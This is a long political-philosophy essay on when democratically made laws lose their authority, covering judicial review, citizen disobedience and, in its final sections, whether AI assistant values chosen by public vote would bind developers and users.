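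Viehoff's condition makes authority depend on voters' reasons, which citizens can seldom check. The homeowners will say that lower property taxes encourage people to look after their houses, and some of them will mean it. Christiano's limit is easier to apply because a tenant can find out whether she had a vote, but not why her neighbours voted as they did. But Viehoff's condition explains why losing to people who never considered one's interests seems worse than losing to people who considered them and misjudged them.

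The two accounts usually agree about the religious sect. If a law takes away its members' votes, Viehoff can say that citizens should obey laws because doing so helps them live as equals, and that a registrar who obeys this law by striking the sect off the roll does the opposite. A ban on the sect's worship is harder for him to deal with if its members keep their votes. He can point to the lack of equal concern if the majority bans it out of contempt, but if the majority sincerely wants to save the sect's souls, he has to appeal to injustice and defend a general rule of disobeying laws that forbid people to practise their religion. Such a rule seems easy to defend, but the defence rests on the importance of religious freedom rather than on equal control.

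The accounts are more likely to differ over the island, where the farmers always outvote the fishing families but want them to do well. Viehoff says that losing is part of democratic politics, and each islander has the same vote. He also says that equal control matters over the course of a relationship rather than in every decision, which might help the fishing families. But even though they always lose, no individual farmer has more control than an individual fisherman, so on his argument the farmers' laws probably bind. Christiano thinks that they do not, at least for the fishing families.

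Niko Kolodny defends a related account in *Rule Over None II* (2014), arguing that democracy is an important part of living as social equals, with nobody above or below anyone else. His concern with hierarchies of regard as well as power suggests another kind of law that might not bind. If a legislature made the sect's members wear a badge but let them vote and worship as before, they would have as much formal power as everyone else, but the law would mark them as lower in standing. Christiano would reach the same conclusion by appealing to the interest in being recognised as an equal.

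### Whether public equality is itself a partisan doctrine

All these accounts rely on claims about equality that some citizens reject. Brettschneider thinks this is a particular problem for Christiano. He uses Rawls's distinction between a comprehensive doctrine, which includes a view of what makes a life good, and a political conception, which covers only what citizens must share to live under the same institutions. He classes public equality as comprehensive because it includes the interest in being at home in the world. He worries that a court enforcing it might go beyond protecting free and equal citizenship and promote controversial moral views. For example, it might strike down a school curriculum because some parents felt the curriculum made them strangers in their own country.

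Christiano replies that public equality is only a minimal framework. He appeals to the interest in being at home to justify certain rights, but he does not give each citizen a right to feel at home. Parents who dislike the curriculum still have their votes, the freedom to teach their children something else in the evenings, and the means to use both. A court applying his standard would ask whether they had lost any of these. The reply works as long as judges enforce the short list of rights without considering the reasons behind it. It is weaker when they must decide how far a right extends, because they will probably have to consider the interest it protects.

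The objection can also start from Christiano's claim that all people have equal dignity. In *Public Equality, Public Reason and Liberal Community*, Zelić (2015) argues that this claim is not too philosophical a foundation for a society whose members disagree about philosophy. Christiano bases dignity on the capacity to recognise and create value, which leaves open which things are valuable. Someone who believes that all value comes from God can still agree that people have this capacity. Rawls based equality on a similar capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life, so his followers could hardly call Christiano's foundation sectarian without saying the same of Rawls's.

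Zelić argues that Christiano applies public equality too narrowly. He thinks it should also guide the reasons citizens give one another when they make binding laws. On his view, they should give priority to values they share as citizens, such as freedom and fairness, over the teachings of a particular church. His example is public funding for stem-cell research, which may lead to treatments for heart disease but destroys human embryos a few days after fertilisation. Zelić is describing how a political community ought to deliberate. He does not think that a citizen who argues from religious doctrine violates democracy or makes anyone a second-class citizen, and he gives no reason to think that a law loses its authority when its supporters argue this way.

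Christiano rejects even this restriction on argument. He imagines Julie, who reasonably believes that employers should have to give jobs to the best-qualified applicants. Others reasonably disagree. If their objection is enough to block the law, they avoid living under a principle they reject, but Julie has to live without one she thinks justice requires. Christiano sees no reason to prefer one imposition to the other. Estlund answers that only imposing the law involves force, because the state would threaten employers with punishment, whereas it does nothing to Julie if there is no law.

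Estlund's distinction is less clear than it looks, because the state is prepared to use force whichever rule it adopts. If Julie is the best-qualified applicant and the employer turns her away, the police will remove her if she tries to start work anyway, because property and contract law already give the employer control over the job. Christiano is therefore right that blocking the new law is not a neutral way to respect both sides, though Estlund may still be right that a new criminal penalty needs a stronger justification than leaving things as they are.

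Estlund makes a broader objection that does not depend on Julie. Christiano's argument for democracy starts from the claim that justice requires advancing everyone's interests equally, so the argument fails if that claim is false. Estlund avoids this risk by not assuming any particular theory of justice. In his view, power over others needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and democracy has authority because it meets this requirement and tends to make good decisions.

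But someone has to decide which points of view are reasonable, and those left out will not think the test neutral. Christiano is more open about this. In a passage Zelić quotes, he writes that people who reject public equality "should know better". No account of democratic authority can be acceptable to everyone, including people who do not think others are their equals. Christiano's premises are stronger than the limits he defends require. Someone could doubt, say, that justice requires equal well-being and still accept those limits, so the sectarianism objection damages his explanation of the limits more than the limits themselves.

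### How deep a disagreement has to go

Estlund describes fair procedures as a fallback. If everyone agrees which policy is best, they can adopt it. If they don't know which is best but agree who would know, they can ask that person. They need a vote only when they cannot agree on either. This suggests that democratic authority extends as far as a certain kind of disagreement does, and Valentini develops such an account.

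She calls a disagreement about justice thin if people agree on what would make a policy just but not on which policy meets that test. Two citizens might both believe that the just tax is the one that produces the most happiness on average, and disagree only about which tax that is. A disagreement is thick if they also disagree about the test, as when one of them cares about happiness, another about God's commands and a third about the position of the poorest. Separately, she calls a disagreement reasonable if neither side is obviously wrong, judged by the liberal commitment to equal respect, so a disagreement with someone who defends slavery is not reasonable.

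On Valentini's account, citizens under thin disagreement can in principle identify experts, and democracy is useful only if it works better than the experts would. Under thick disagreement they can't, because each side has its own idea of who the experts are. A Catholic might trust a bishop and a utilitarian an economist. Imposing one reasonable view on everyone else would then fail to respect them as rational people, so Valentini concludes that equal respect itself requires a vote. This also answers the instrumentalist's puzzle about a vote to end support for the poor. Nobody can assume that the poor have a right to that support, because citizens disagree about what the poor have a right to.

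For Christiano, reasonable disagreement is enough to give an equal say intrinsic value, whereas Valentini requires the disagreement to be thick as well. Her account therefore gives democratic procedures intrinsic value in fewer cases. If everyone agreed that a just speed limit was whichever one saved the most lives for a given amount of delay, she would see no injustice in leaving the choice to road engineers. Christiano would worry that the engineers lived in cities and misjudged the needs of people on country roads. His worry is reasonable, because people who agree on a test can still apply it in ways that favour themselves, and an equal vote partly protects against that.

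Valentini argues that core rights should not be put to a vote because nobody can reasonably deny them. Her list includes some rights that Christiano's does not, namely rights to food, shelter, education and sanitation. She uses the 2009 referendum in which Swiss voters banned the building of minarets to show that it is not always clear whether a law violates a core right. She writes that the ban strikes most people as unjust, but that some argue it does not obviously violate religious freedom, because Muslims can still worship and the discrimination is arguably only symbolic.

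Christiano has more to say about this case, because symbols affect whether people can see that others regard them as equals. A ban on all towers above a certain height would be an ordinary planning rule, but when only one religion's towers are banned, its members can see what that implies about their standing without any theory of justice. Even so, Christiano would have to show that the ban violated the core of their rights, and a defender would say that a mosque without a minaret is still a mosque. Reasonable people may disagree about whether the case meets his requirement of clarity, as they may about Valentini's test.

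### A severe injustice that nobody can see

The accounts differ most when a law does terrible harm to a few people without anyone knowing. Suppose a legislature votes to drain a marsh for farmland, after an open debate in which everyone had an equal say. The drains pass an old mine and carry a colourless, tasteless compound into the wells of forty families. Over ten years it damages their children's brains. The parents notice that the children learn slowly, but some children everywhere learn slowly, and no ordinary water test detects the compound. The law requires an engineer to open the sluices every morning.

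For Arneson, the damage counts against the law from the first day. It may have been sensible to obey the law given what people knew, but an instrumentalist can say that the law was never in fact worth obeying. Valentini's account leads to a similar judgment about justice. The children have lost their bodily integrity, which no vote may take from them, and chemists rather than a majority should determine whether the water is poisonous. However, she is explaining when justice requires democracy, so concluding that the engineer had no duty to obey would require a further argument.

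Equality of power and standing helps less. The forty families had as much control over the law as anyone else, and their neighbours wished them well. Viehoff can still appeal to injustice by defending a general rule that people should not carry out a law once they have proof that it is poisoning someone. The rule would do little harm to equality, because proof of poisoning is very different from a private opinion about fair taxes. But it applies only once somebody has the proof. Kolodny's concern with hierarchy seems to fit the case even less well, since nobody looks down on the families or has power over them that others lack.

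Christiano has to say that the drainage law had full authority during those ten years. A person making a reasonable effort could not have discovered what it was doing, so it did not publicly treat the families as inferiors. The law wronged them enormously, but it did not violate public equality. Brettschneider would also grant the law some authority, though he could add that the violation of the children's rights outweighed that authority all along, whether or not anyone knew.

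The case changes if the ministry knew about the compound and locked the report away, because it then deliberately kept from the families information they needed to defend their interests. Viehoff can say that the ministry used unequal power to shape the common rules, and that its officials did not show equal concern. Christiano can say that the ministry denied the families a way to find out how their society treated them. He would need to count the concealment itself as the public violation, since the poisoning was still invisible. That is plausible if citizens could have found out that officials were hiding something. If they could not have, Christiano can again say little until the secret comes out, which is awkward because better concealment should not give a government more authority.

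If the engineer buys a new instrument, tests the water and learns the truth before anyone else does, he ought to leave the sluices shut. All of these accounts can be made to give that answer, but Christiano needs an external limit to reach it, as he did with the gunner, because the engineer still has a duty to obey the law and the harm to the children outweighs it. Once the engineer publishes his results and other chemists confirm them, a legislature that keeps the drains open is knowingly sacrificing forty families to the farmers, and the law loses its authority altogether. An instrumentalist will object that the water was just as poisonous the week before. Christiano can accept this, because for him authority depends on how citizens visibly treat one another, which changed when the results were confirmed. But the children's injuries did not depend on that, and under a theory with only his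 internal limit they would have counted against the law's authority ten years late.

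## Who may judge that a legislature has crossed the limit

Suppose the registrar decides that the law against the sect has no authority and leaves its members on the electoral roll. He may be right about the law, but he may not have been entitled to act on his own opinion of it. Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for cases where a state makes and enforces laws that do not morally bind the people they apply to. On Christiano's theory, such a gap can exist before anyone has noticed it, if a reasonable effort would reveal it. People can also be mistaken in thinking they have found one.

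It matters who judges because, as Christiano concedes, people disagree about which liberal rights are basic and where they end. Suppose a legislature bans racist leaflets. A printer thinks the ban suspends a core freedom, so she has no duty to obey it, while her neighbour thinks it is an ordinary law that the printer must obey even if she dislikes it. If each acts on their own opinion, they return to the kind of conflict that voting was supposed to settle.

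### Waldron's case for voting on rights

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that citizens should settle this conflict by an equal vote too. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues against judicial review, the power of courts to strike down legislation, in societies where the elected legislature and the courts both work reasonably well, most members care about individual and minority rights, and they disagree in good faith about what those rights require.

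Waldron argues that a rule letting the legislature's decision stand unless it violates rights would settle nothing, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. This is a serious objection to Christiano, whose limit on authority looks very much like that rule.

Christiano could answer that his limit protects only the core of each right, and that people disagree mostly about the edges. Waldron denies that disagreement is mostly about the edges. Two people who disagree about banning racist speech may both think that free speech matters a great deal and that the ban raises a central question about it. He says the same of disputes about abortion, campaign spending and the rights of criminal suspects.

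Waldron's main argument is about how to justify a decision to the person who loses. If the printer asks why a few hundred legislators should decide what she can print, the answer is that she had the same part in electing them as everyone else. If she then asks why the legislators who agreed with her did not count for more, Waldron replies that majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally.

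Suppose a court strikes down the ban by five votes to four. The printer's neighbour, who supported the ban, can ask the same questions. An elected president may have chosen the judges and an elected senate approved them, but Waldron calls this defence "a staggeringly inadequate response", because legislators answer regularly to voters and judges do not. The judges also settled their disagreement by majority vote. Citizens have a claim to equal votes because the law governs all of them. Judges represent nobody, so it is hard to see what entitles each of them to an equal vote on other people's rights.

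All this might be tolerable if courts protected rights much better than legislatures do, but Waldron thinks the evidence for that is inconclusive. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment for murder, without a court forcing it to. Members debating abortion discussed the status of the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women, whereas judges, in his view, spend most of their time on texts and precedents. American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935, and in 1944 the Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from internment.

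Ten takes the opposite view of one of these examples. He suggests that a legislature should perhaps not vote on whether adults may have homosexual sex, since popular prejudice could decide the result. Parliament's vote shows that a majority can protect an unpopular minority. But British courts had sent men to prison under the old law for decades before Parliament changed it, so the example does not wholly favour Waldron.

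Waldron also thinks that people talk too loosely about the tyranny of the majority. He distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who lose a vote, from a topical minority, the people whose rights are at stake in it. A man who votes for abortion rights and loses belongs only to the first, because the law does not restrict what he may do with his own body. Losing a vote is not in itself oppression, but there is a danger of it when the same people make up both minorities, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. Waldron expects this overlap to be rare where people take each other's rights seriously. For example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them.

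### How much disagreement is reasonable

In *Waldron on law and disagreement* (2000), Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument. If people reasonably disagree about everything, he argues, they also reasonably disagree about Waldron's account of what makes a decision legitimate. They would then need another procedure to settle that disagreement, and another to settle any disagreement about that procedure.

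Waldron answers that Christiano has not shown this regress to be a real problem. People need some procedure to act together, so they have to consider the reasons for different procedures even though they will disagree about those too. This is true, but it does not explain why the procedure should be an equal vote. Suppose some farmers on the island think that only landowners should vote. The islanders cannot settle this by voting until they know who may vote on it. At some point they have to insist on equality against people who reject it. Waldron is willing to insist on it for the vote, and Christiano can ask why the islanders should not do the same for freedom of worship.

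Christiano also doubts that reasonable disagreement is as widespread as Waldron claims. This matters because, as Estlund points out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Waldron's argument rests on the partly moral claim that people's disagreement is reasonable, not just on the observable fact that they disagree. The existence of people who want to ban the sect's worship doesn't show that the sect's freedom is an open question.

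The two philosophers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Waldron assumes that every adult can vote and that most people care about minority rights. A law that takes away the sect's votes conflicts with the first assumption, and a ban on its worship passed by people who despise the sect conflicts with the second. Waldron accepts that his argument fails in such cases. He also accepts that it may fail for minorities like the fishing families, who share too few interests with others to form coalitions, though he is mainly thinking of victims of prejudice.

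Waldron and Christiano may even agree about the racist leaflets. If informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the ban suspends a core freedom, the ban is not a clear violation of public equality, and Christiano has to say that the printer should obey it. They still disagree about who decides whether a violation is clear. Waldron would normally trust the legislature, while Christiano would allow a court to decide, but only if it was good at telling clear violations from other laws.

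### What a reliable court would have to do

Christiano thinks that a court destroys nothing of value when it strikes down a law that clearly violates public equality. He therefore considers its power to do this legitimate if it reliably strikes down laws that violate public equality and reliably lets other laws stand. He is not sure that United States courts meet this test.

This test is harder to meet than it may seem, because most laws in a tolerable democracy do not violate public equality. Suppose a legislature passes 1,000 laws, 10 of which violate public equality, and a court reviews them all. If the court strikes down 8 of the 10 violations and wrongly strikes down 5 per cent of the other 990 laws, or about 50, then only about one in seven of the roughly 58 laws it strikes down is a violation.

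This court decides about 95 per cent of its cases correctly, but a court that never struck down a law would be right 99 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether judicial review is worth having.

In a worse democracy, a much larger share of the same judges' decisions to strike down laws would be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 laws were violations and the court made mistakes at the same rates, it would strike down 160 violations and 40 sound laws, so it would be right four times in five. Christiano accepts that some societies may have reason to give courts more power than others do. But a country with many bad laws may also have bad judges. If they share the legislators' prejudices, they will miss far more than two violations in ten.

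The court would also do better if people challenged only suspicious laws. If it heard cases about all 10 violations and 100 of the sound laws, it would strike down 8 violations and 5 sound laws, so about three in five of the laws it struck down would be violations. This may be closer to how courts work, though people also challenge laws that cost them money, and the American employers who challenged labour statutes had a lot of money at stake.

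Someone might accept these mistakes in order to protect rights. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to convict fewer innocent ones, and the law professor Richard Fallon defended judicial review against Waldron along similar lines. Harvard Law School's *As judicial review is questioned Fallon offers an answer* reports that he called his case "uneasy" because some of its premises would be hard to prove conclusively. In the original example, the court strikes down 50 sound laws to remove 8 violations. This is worthwhile only if leaving a violation in force is more than about six times as bad as losing a sound law.

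Preventing a violation may be worth losing a sound law if the violation denies a sect the vote and the sound law concerns parking. But Christiano cannot treat the loss of sound laws as minor, because citizens treated one another as equals by voting on them. Some of those laws may also have protected people. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that sought to protect African Americans from slave-catchers.

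All these calculations work only if someone can tell which laws are violations. Hutchinson (2009) doubts that there are reliable grounds for deciding disputed rights correctly, and thinks Waldron and Fallon both assume them too readily. Without such grounds, arguments about which institution gets better results depend on prior views about who ought to decide.

Christiano's test is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because it concerns only clear violations. We can see that informed people reasonably disagree about the ban on racist leaflets without knowing whether the ban is just. A court that strikes it down has therefore failed Christiano's test, whichever side is right about free speech. A five-to-four vote is some evidence of this failure, since four judges who studied the law did not think it was a violation.

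This suggests that a court should need more than a bare majority to strike down a law. South Korea's constitution requires six of the nine judges on its Constitutional Court to agree. If such a rule led the court in the example to strike down 6 violations instead of 8, and 5 sound laws instead of 50, the court would be right more than half the time when it struck down a law. The rule would be harmful if several judges shared the majority's contempt for the sect, because they could then stop the court from striking down even the clearest violation.

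### Courts that a legislature can answer

A country can also let its courts criticise laws without giving the courts the final say. In the United Kingdom, a court can declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, but the statute remains in force. A minister may then change it through a faster procedure than usual. Waldron calls this weak judicial review and has no objection to it. He accepts that legislators may not foresee which rights a law will affect, and that citizens need a way to tell them.

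The law that accidentally excluded people who live on canal boats from voting shows the value of this arrangement. One of them could challenge the law in court, and the court could explain what the legislators had overlooked. The legislators would probably correct the law, since they never meant to exclude anyone. If they refused, they could no longer claim that they didn't know about the exclusion.

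In the example of the 1,000 laws, suppose the court can only object to the 58 laws, and the legislature then reconsiders them. If the legislature repeals 6 of the 8 violations and keeps 45 of the 50 sound laws, the country loses 5 sound laws instead of 50, but keeps 2 violations that a court with the final say would have removed. Rosalind Dixon, in *The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2017), argues that weak review can improve results in this way even for people who accept Waldron's main argument. She adds that the case for weak review depends on each country's history and practice, and that a stronger power may be justified where democracy works badly.

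Weak review helps the sect much less. The majority meant to take away the sect's votes, so a court would only tell the legislators something they already knew. They might repeal the law because they were embarrassed or because some of their voters were ashamed of it, but they might also ignore the court.

Canada's arrangement falls between these two. Its courts can refuse to apply a law that violates the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but a legislature can prevent this for many laws by declaring that they operate "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights. Waldron noted in 2006 that legislatures rarely did so, but in 2019 Quebec used this power to protect a law forbidding teachers, police officers and some other public employees to wear religious symbols at work. The law's supporters say it keeps the state neutral between religions. Its opponents say it mainly burdens a few religious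 minorities, who can see that it was not written with their lives in mind.

Waldron has a different complaint, that legislators who use the clause seem to admit that they are overriding rights, when they may sincerely believe that the court has misunderstood those rights. His complaint is fair when the disagreement is reasonable, but when the violation is clear, the wording usefully makes legislators say openly that they are overriding rights.

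On Christiano's theory, none of these institutions can give authority to a law that clearly crosses the limit. If a court upholds the law against the sect, or the legislature passes it again after a court has objected, the police know what they may enforce, but the sect's members still have no say. But if a court mistakenly strikes down a tax, citizens have good reason to accept the mistake until they can correct it, provided they set up the court by an equal vote and it is generally reliable.

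### Citizens who decide for themselves

If a law has no authority, a citizen has no duty to obey it, whether or not a court has said so. This seems to let each citizen decide for herself which laws to obey. But like the taxpayer, she could then easily put her own judgment above everyone else's while believing that she was defending equality.

If a million citizens each judged laws as accurately as the court in the example, and made their mistakes independently, each would wrongly disobey about 50 sound laws, and about 50,000 people would disobey any given sound law. No tax or traffic rule would apply to everyone. In practice, their mistakes would not be independent, because people tend to favour their own interests. They would find violations of equality in their own tax bills much more often than in other people's.

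A citizen's mistakes also do less damage than a court's. If a member of the sect wrongly concludes that a noise rule is an attack on her religion and ignores it, her neighbours lose a quiet evening, whereas a court making the same mistake would strike down the rule for the whole country. How she acts on her belief also matters. Worshipping in defiance of a ban takes nothing from anyone else, but refusing to pay tax because of the ban withholds money she still owes.

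A citizen who thinks the legislature has crossed the limit can use Christiano's requirement of clarity to check her judgment. She should be able to point to evidence that her neighbours could confirm with reasonable effort, such as a list of people the registrar has struck off the electoral roll. If her case depends on a theory of justice that they reasonably reject, she should obey the law and argue for its repeal. Open disobedience, as in civil disobedience, helps because it lets others examine her reasons.

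She should also take account of court rulings. Of the 942 laws that the court in the example upholds, only 2 are violations. Unless she has special knowledge about a law, the court's decision to uphold it is strong evidence that she is wrong to think it a violation. But she often does have such knowledge. For example, a woman who goes to vote and finds that people of her religion are barred from voting knows without a court ruling that she has lost her vote.

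The registrar's position is harder, because he holds a public office and his decisions affect thousands of people. If registrars generally followed their own opinions, one might remove people he thought unfit to vote, just as this one keeps the sect's members on the roll. If there is time, the registrar has good reason to ask a court for a ruling first. If the election is tomorrow, he must choose between a small risk of wrongly letting some people vote and the near certainty of helping to exclude people who have done nothing wrong. He should let them vote and say publicly that he has done so.

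### Whether someone else would protect rights better

A person who distrusts both majorities and individual citizens might look instead to a liberal autocracy, which protects personal freedoms without holding free elections. Ten mentions such regimes, citing the journalist Fareed Zakaria, but suspects that talk of "illiberal democracies" may rest on too narrow an idea of democracy, one that requires little more than elections and majority rule.

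Christiano would compare any liberal authoritarian state with the democracy it replaced. He calls such states "social and political anomalies" because their rulers cannot be relied on to keep protecting rights. Hong Kong under British rule is perhaps the best-known example. Its people had independent courts and a free press but never a fully elected government. When Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, they could not stop it by voting.

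A single example proves little, and Christiano relies mainly on two statistical studies. In the first, Davenport and Armstrong examined whether more democratic governments, among 147 countries, were less likely to commit abuses such as torture and political killing. Their methods allowed the effect of each step towards democracy to vary. They found that more democracy made no noticeable difference until a country reached a certain level, above which repression fell as democracy increased.

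In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a standard measure of democracy into its components and compared each with governments' records on the same kinds of abuse. Competition between several parties seemed to matter more than the other components. Only the most fully democratic states had clearly better records, so a country that moved part of the way from autocracy to democracy was unlikely to improve much.

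These findings support Christiano's claim about robust democracies and explain why he does not extend it to all elected governments. They are less useful for judging his limits on authority. A government can take away a sect's votes or close its meeting houses without torturing or killing anyone, so such a violation might not appear in the data. The studies also cannot rule out that something else, such as a long period of peace, made some countries both more democratic and less violent.

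Christiano explains the pattern by saying that democratic politicians must win over people who disagree with them, which filters out many of the worst proposals. He recognises that his distrust of rule by a small minority also counts against courts, and says one should "tread very carefully" before using undemocratic institutions to limit democracy. A court has less power than an autocrat because it can usually strike down laws but not write them. The evidence about autocracies therefore does not show that judicial review is harmful, but it does not support judicial review either.

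*Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compared the rights in national constitutions with how governments behaved. It found little evidence that governments respected those rights more where independent courts could review legislation. Courts may still help in some cases, since an average across countries can hide successes and failures. The study also doesn't show how often courts strike down sound laws, which is the other half of Christiano's test.

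A government may also take control of the court. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's governing party changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges and increased their number from 11 to 15. Within a few years, it had chosen most of the judges. Such a court may still strike down some laws, but it is least likely to strike down the laws the government most wants to keep.

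A court can do worse than fail to object, as Bolivia's constitutional court did. In a 2016 referendum, voters narrowly refused to let President Evo Morales run for another term. The following year, the court set aside term limits, reasoning that they violated the rights of politicians who wanted to stand again. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later concluded that presidents have no human right to indefinite re-election. Voters had elected the Bolivian judges, but the legislature, which Morales's party controlled, had chosen the candidates.

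In such a country, giving the court the final say would be worse than having no judicial review. Christiano's test therefore has to apply to the court as it is now, not as it was when citizens gave it its powers. Citizens can judge the court by the same standard of clarity they use for the legislature. They do not need an expert theory of rights to see that a governing party has chosen most of the judges, or that those judges have cancelled a referendum result to the party's benefit.

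## Where the limits would fall for democratically chosen AI values

The companies that make AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude currently decide what the assistants will help with, whom they will help and how they will deal with questions that divide people. The written rules and training choices that settle these matters are the assistants' values. If citizens chose these values by an equal vote instead, the result would have some authority under Christiano's theory, but that authority would be limited.

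Nobody seems to have worked out where the limits would fall, so any answer is a reconstruction from what Christiano says about legislatures. His *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* is about a different danger, that people who can target political messages by computer will manipulate people who lack the time and information to notice.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri comes closer to the question. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he proposes that the public should draft the rules for AI systems. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), he argues that even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not accept its makers' right to set the rules. He uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those who hold power exercise it rightfully.

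Authority in Christiano's sense does not depend on what people believe. Nobody would have a duty to obey a rule that excluded the sect, even if most citizens accepted it and the sect's own members had grown used to it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Abiri explicitly uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, so his argument leaves open what anyone owes to a set of AI values that the public has chosen.

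### Two companies that asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group in San Francisco, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey firm supplied 1,002 people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The firm's data did not allow matching by race, and the researchers left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone.

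Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how the chatbot should behave, and each could add statements after voting 30 times. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and offensive statements, which left 275, then kept those with the most support across two groups of like-minded voters. They trained a model on the result using Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model evaluates possible answers against a written list of principles and is trained on those evaluations.

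About half the ideas in the public's list of principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Compared with the model trained on Anthropic's list, the model trained on the public's showed less social bias on all nine dimensions Huang and colleagues tested, and it did about as well in language and mathematics. But they had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

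OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings, but did not vote on rules. OpenAI had picked the requests because people might disagree about the best answer. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

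People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on these disagreements, then adopted some and declined others, without asking the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

An average of 80 per cent could hide a group that usually disagreed. If nine people in ten agreed with the ranking 85 per cent of the time, the remaining tenth could agree only 35 per cent of the time and the average would still be 80.

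In both exercises the organisers also made choices that could affect the result. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the voting. They left out some statements they thought training could not put into practice, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that designers can control such a process to get the result they want while appearing to defer to society. Huang and colleagues listed their choices and published the votes, which makes such manipulation easier to detect.

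The training method does not make a set of values democratic either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main alternative to Constitutional AI, people compare possible answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that both methods are ways of putting values into a model, whoever chose the values. One philosopher could write the whole constitution, and although comparing answers can sound like an election, a company could hire all its raters from one town.

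Neither exercise gave most of the people it affected a vote, and in both the company kept the final decision. On Christiano's theory, the resulting rules therefore have no democratic authority. A user who gets round one of them is not putting her judgment above her neighbours' equal say, because they had none. She may still have reason to comply, either because she promised to when she accepted the terms of service or because she trusts the rule as a hiker trusts a guide.

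The company can still wrong people. If it told its assistant to insult the sect, consulting a thousand people first would not excuse the insult. But the objection would be that the company had treated the sect badly, not that it had exceeded authority that voters gave it.

### What a law would change

Abiri proposes something much closer to legislation. Citizens would draft a constitution for AI through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier (most advanced) model that operates in the country. He calls this a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that training on written principles works as developers claim.

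If an elected legislature enacted such a constitution, citizens would have the same say in it as in the income tax. The subject also suits an equal vote, at least in a country where people rely on AI assistants at school, at work and when they are ill, because most citizens there would have a good deal at stake in how assistants behave, and they already share a common world.

It is less obvious who would owe obedience. Steingrüber and Baum argue that AI values usually raise a question of coercion rather than authority. A self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed limits how fast its passenger travels without commanding the passenger to slow down. Similarly, a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat gives its user no duty to be a vegetarian.

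They are right about the user, but a law on AI values also governs how developers train their models. An engineer who thinks one of the rules is foolish is in the taxpayer's position. If she quietly leaves the rule out, she decides alone a question on which everyone had an equal say. The user has a similar but smaller duty not to defeat the rule by tampering with the assistant.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that whether an assistant's refusal coerces people depends on whether they can easily go elsewhere. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, a user who can get it in a shop or through another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that keeping several differently trained assistants available might prevent coercion without a vote. A law that covers every assistant in the country stops people from switching to one with different rules,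 so it needs a justification that one company's rule may not.

They also raise the difficulty that some of the people affected may reasonably reject the assumptions behind any vote, such as the assumption that votes should be equal. This is much like the regress objection that Christiano raised against Waldron. Christiano would deny that anyone can reasonably reject equality.

### People who use the assistant but cannot vote

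A law on AI values will often affect people outside the country that passed it. Suppose the United States enacted rules for AI assistants and American companies applied them everywhere. A teacher in Nairobi who used an assistant to plan lessons would have some requests refused under rules she had no say in.

Christiano thinks outsiders should respect a democracy's decisions because they reflect the interests of its members, which matter as much as the outsiders' own. The teacher therefore has a reason not to help Americans get around the rules in America. But Americans' interests are hardly involved in her own classroom, so she has little reason to treat the rules as binding there, and for her the American vote has no more authority than a company's decision.

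Kenya's parliament could pass its own rules, since a company can give the same model different instructions in different countries. The teacher would then have a vote on the rules she lived under. But if the company could easily afford to leave Kenya and Kenyan schools could not easily do without its model, parliament might have to accept whatever the company offered. Christiano thinks that when one society blatantly takes unfair advantage of another, it publicly treats the other's people as inferiors.

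A single worldwide vote would not obviously be fairer. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people. Some voters would also depend on AI assistants every day while others never used one, and equal votes are much harder to justify when people's stakes differ this much.

The migrant who has lived in a country for fifteen years without a vote has a stronger complaint than the teacher. She may have to use the same assistant as her neighbours to deal with her employer, her doctor and her children's school. The rules governing the assistant affect her life as much as theirs, and no other country's parliament can change them for her.

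### Refusing to help one religion

Suppose that, after an open debate in which every citizen had an equal say, a country's legislature passes an act on the values of every AI assistant sold there. One rule forbids assistants to help members of the small sect with their worship, though that worship is lawful. An assistant will draft a Methodist wedding service or explain when the Ramadan fast begins, but it will refuse to print a sect member's prayers in large type for her grandmother.

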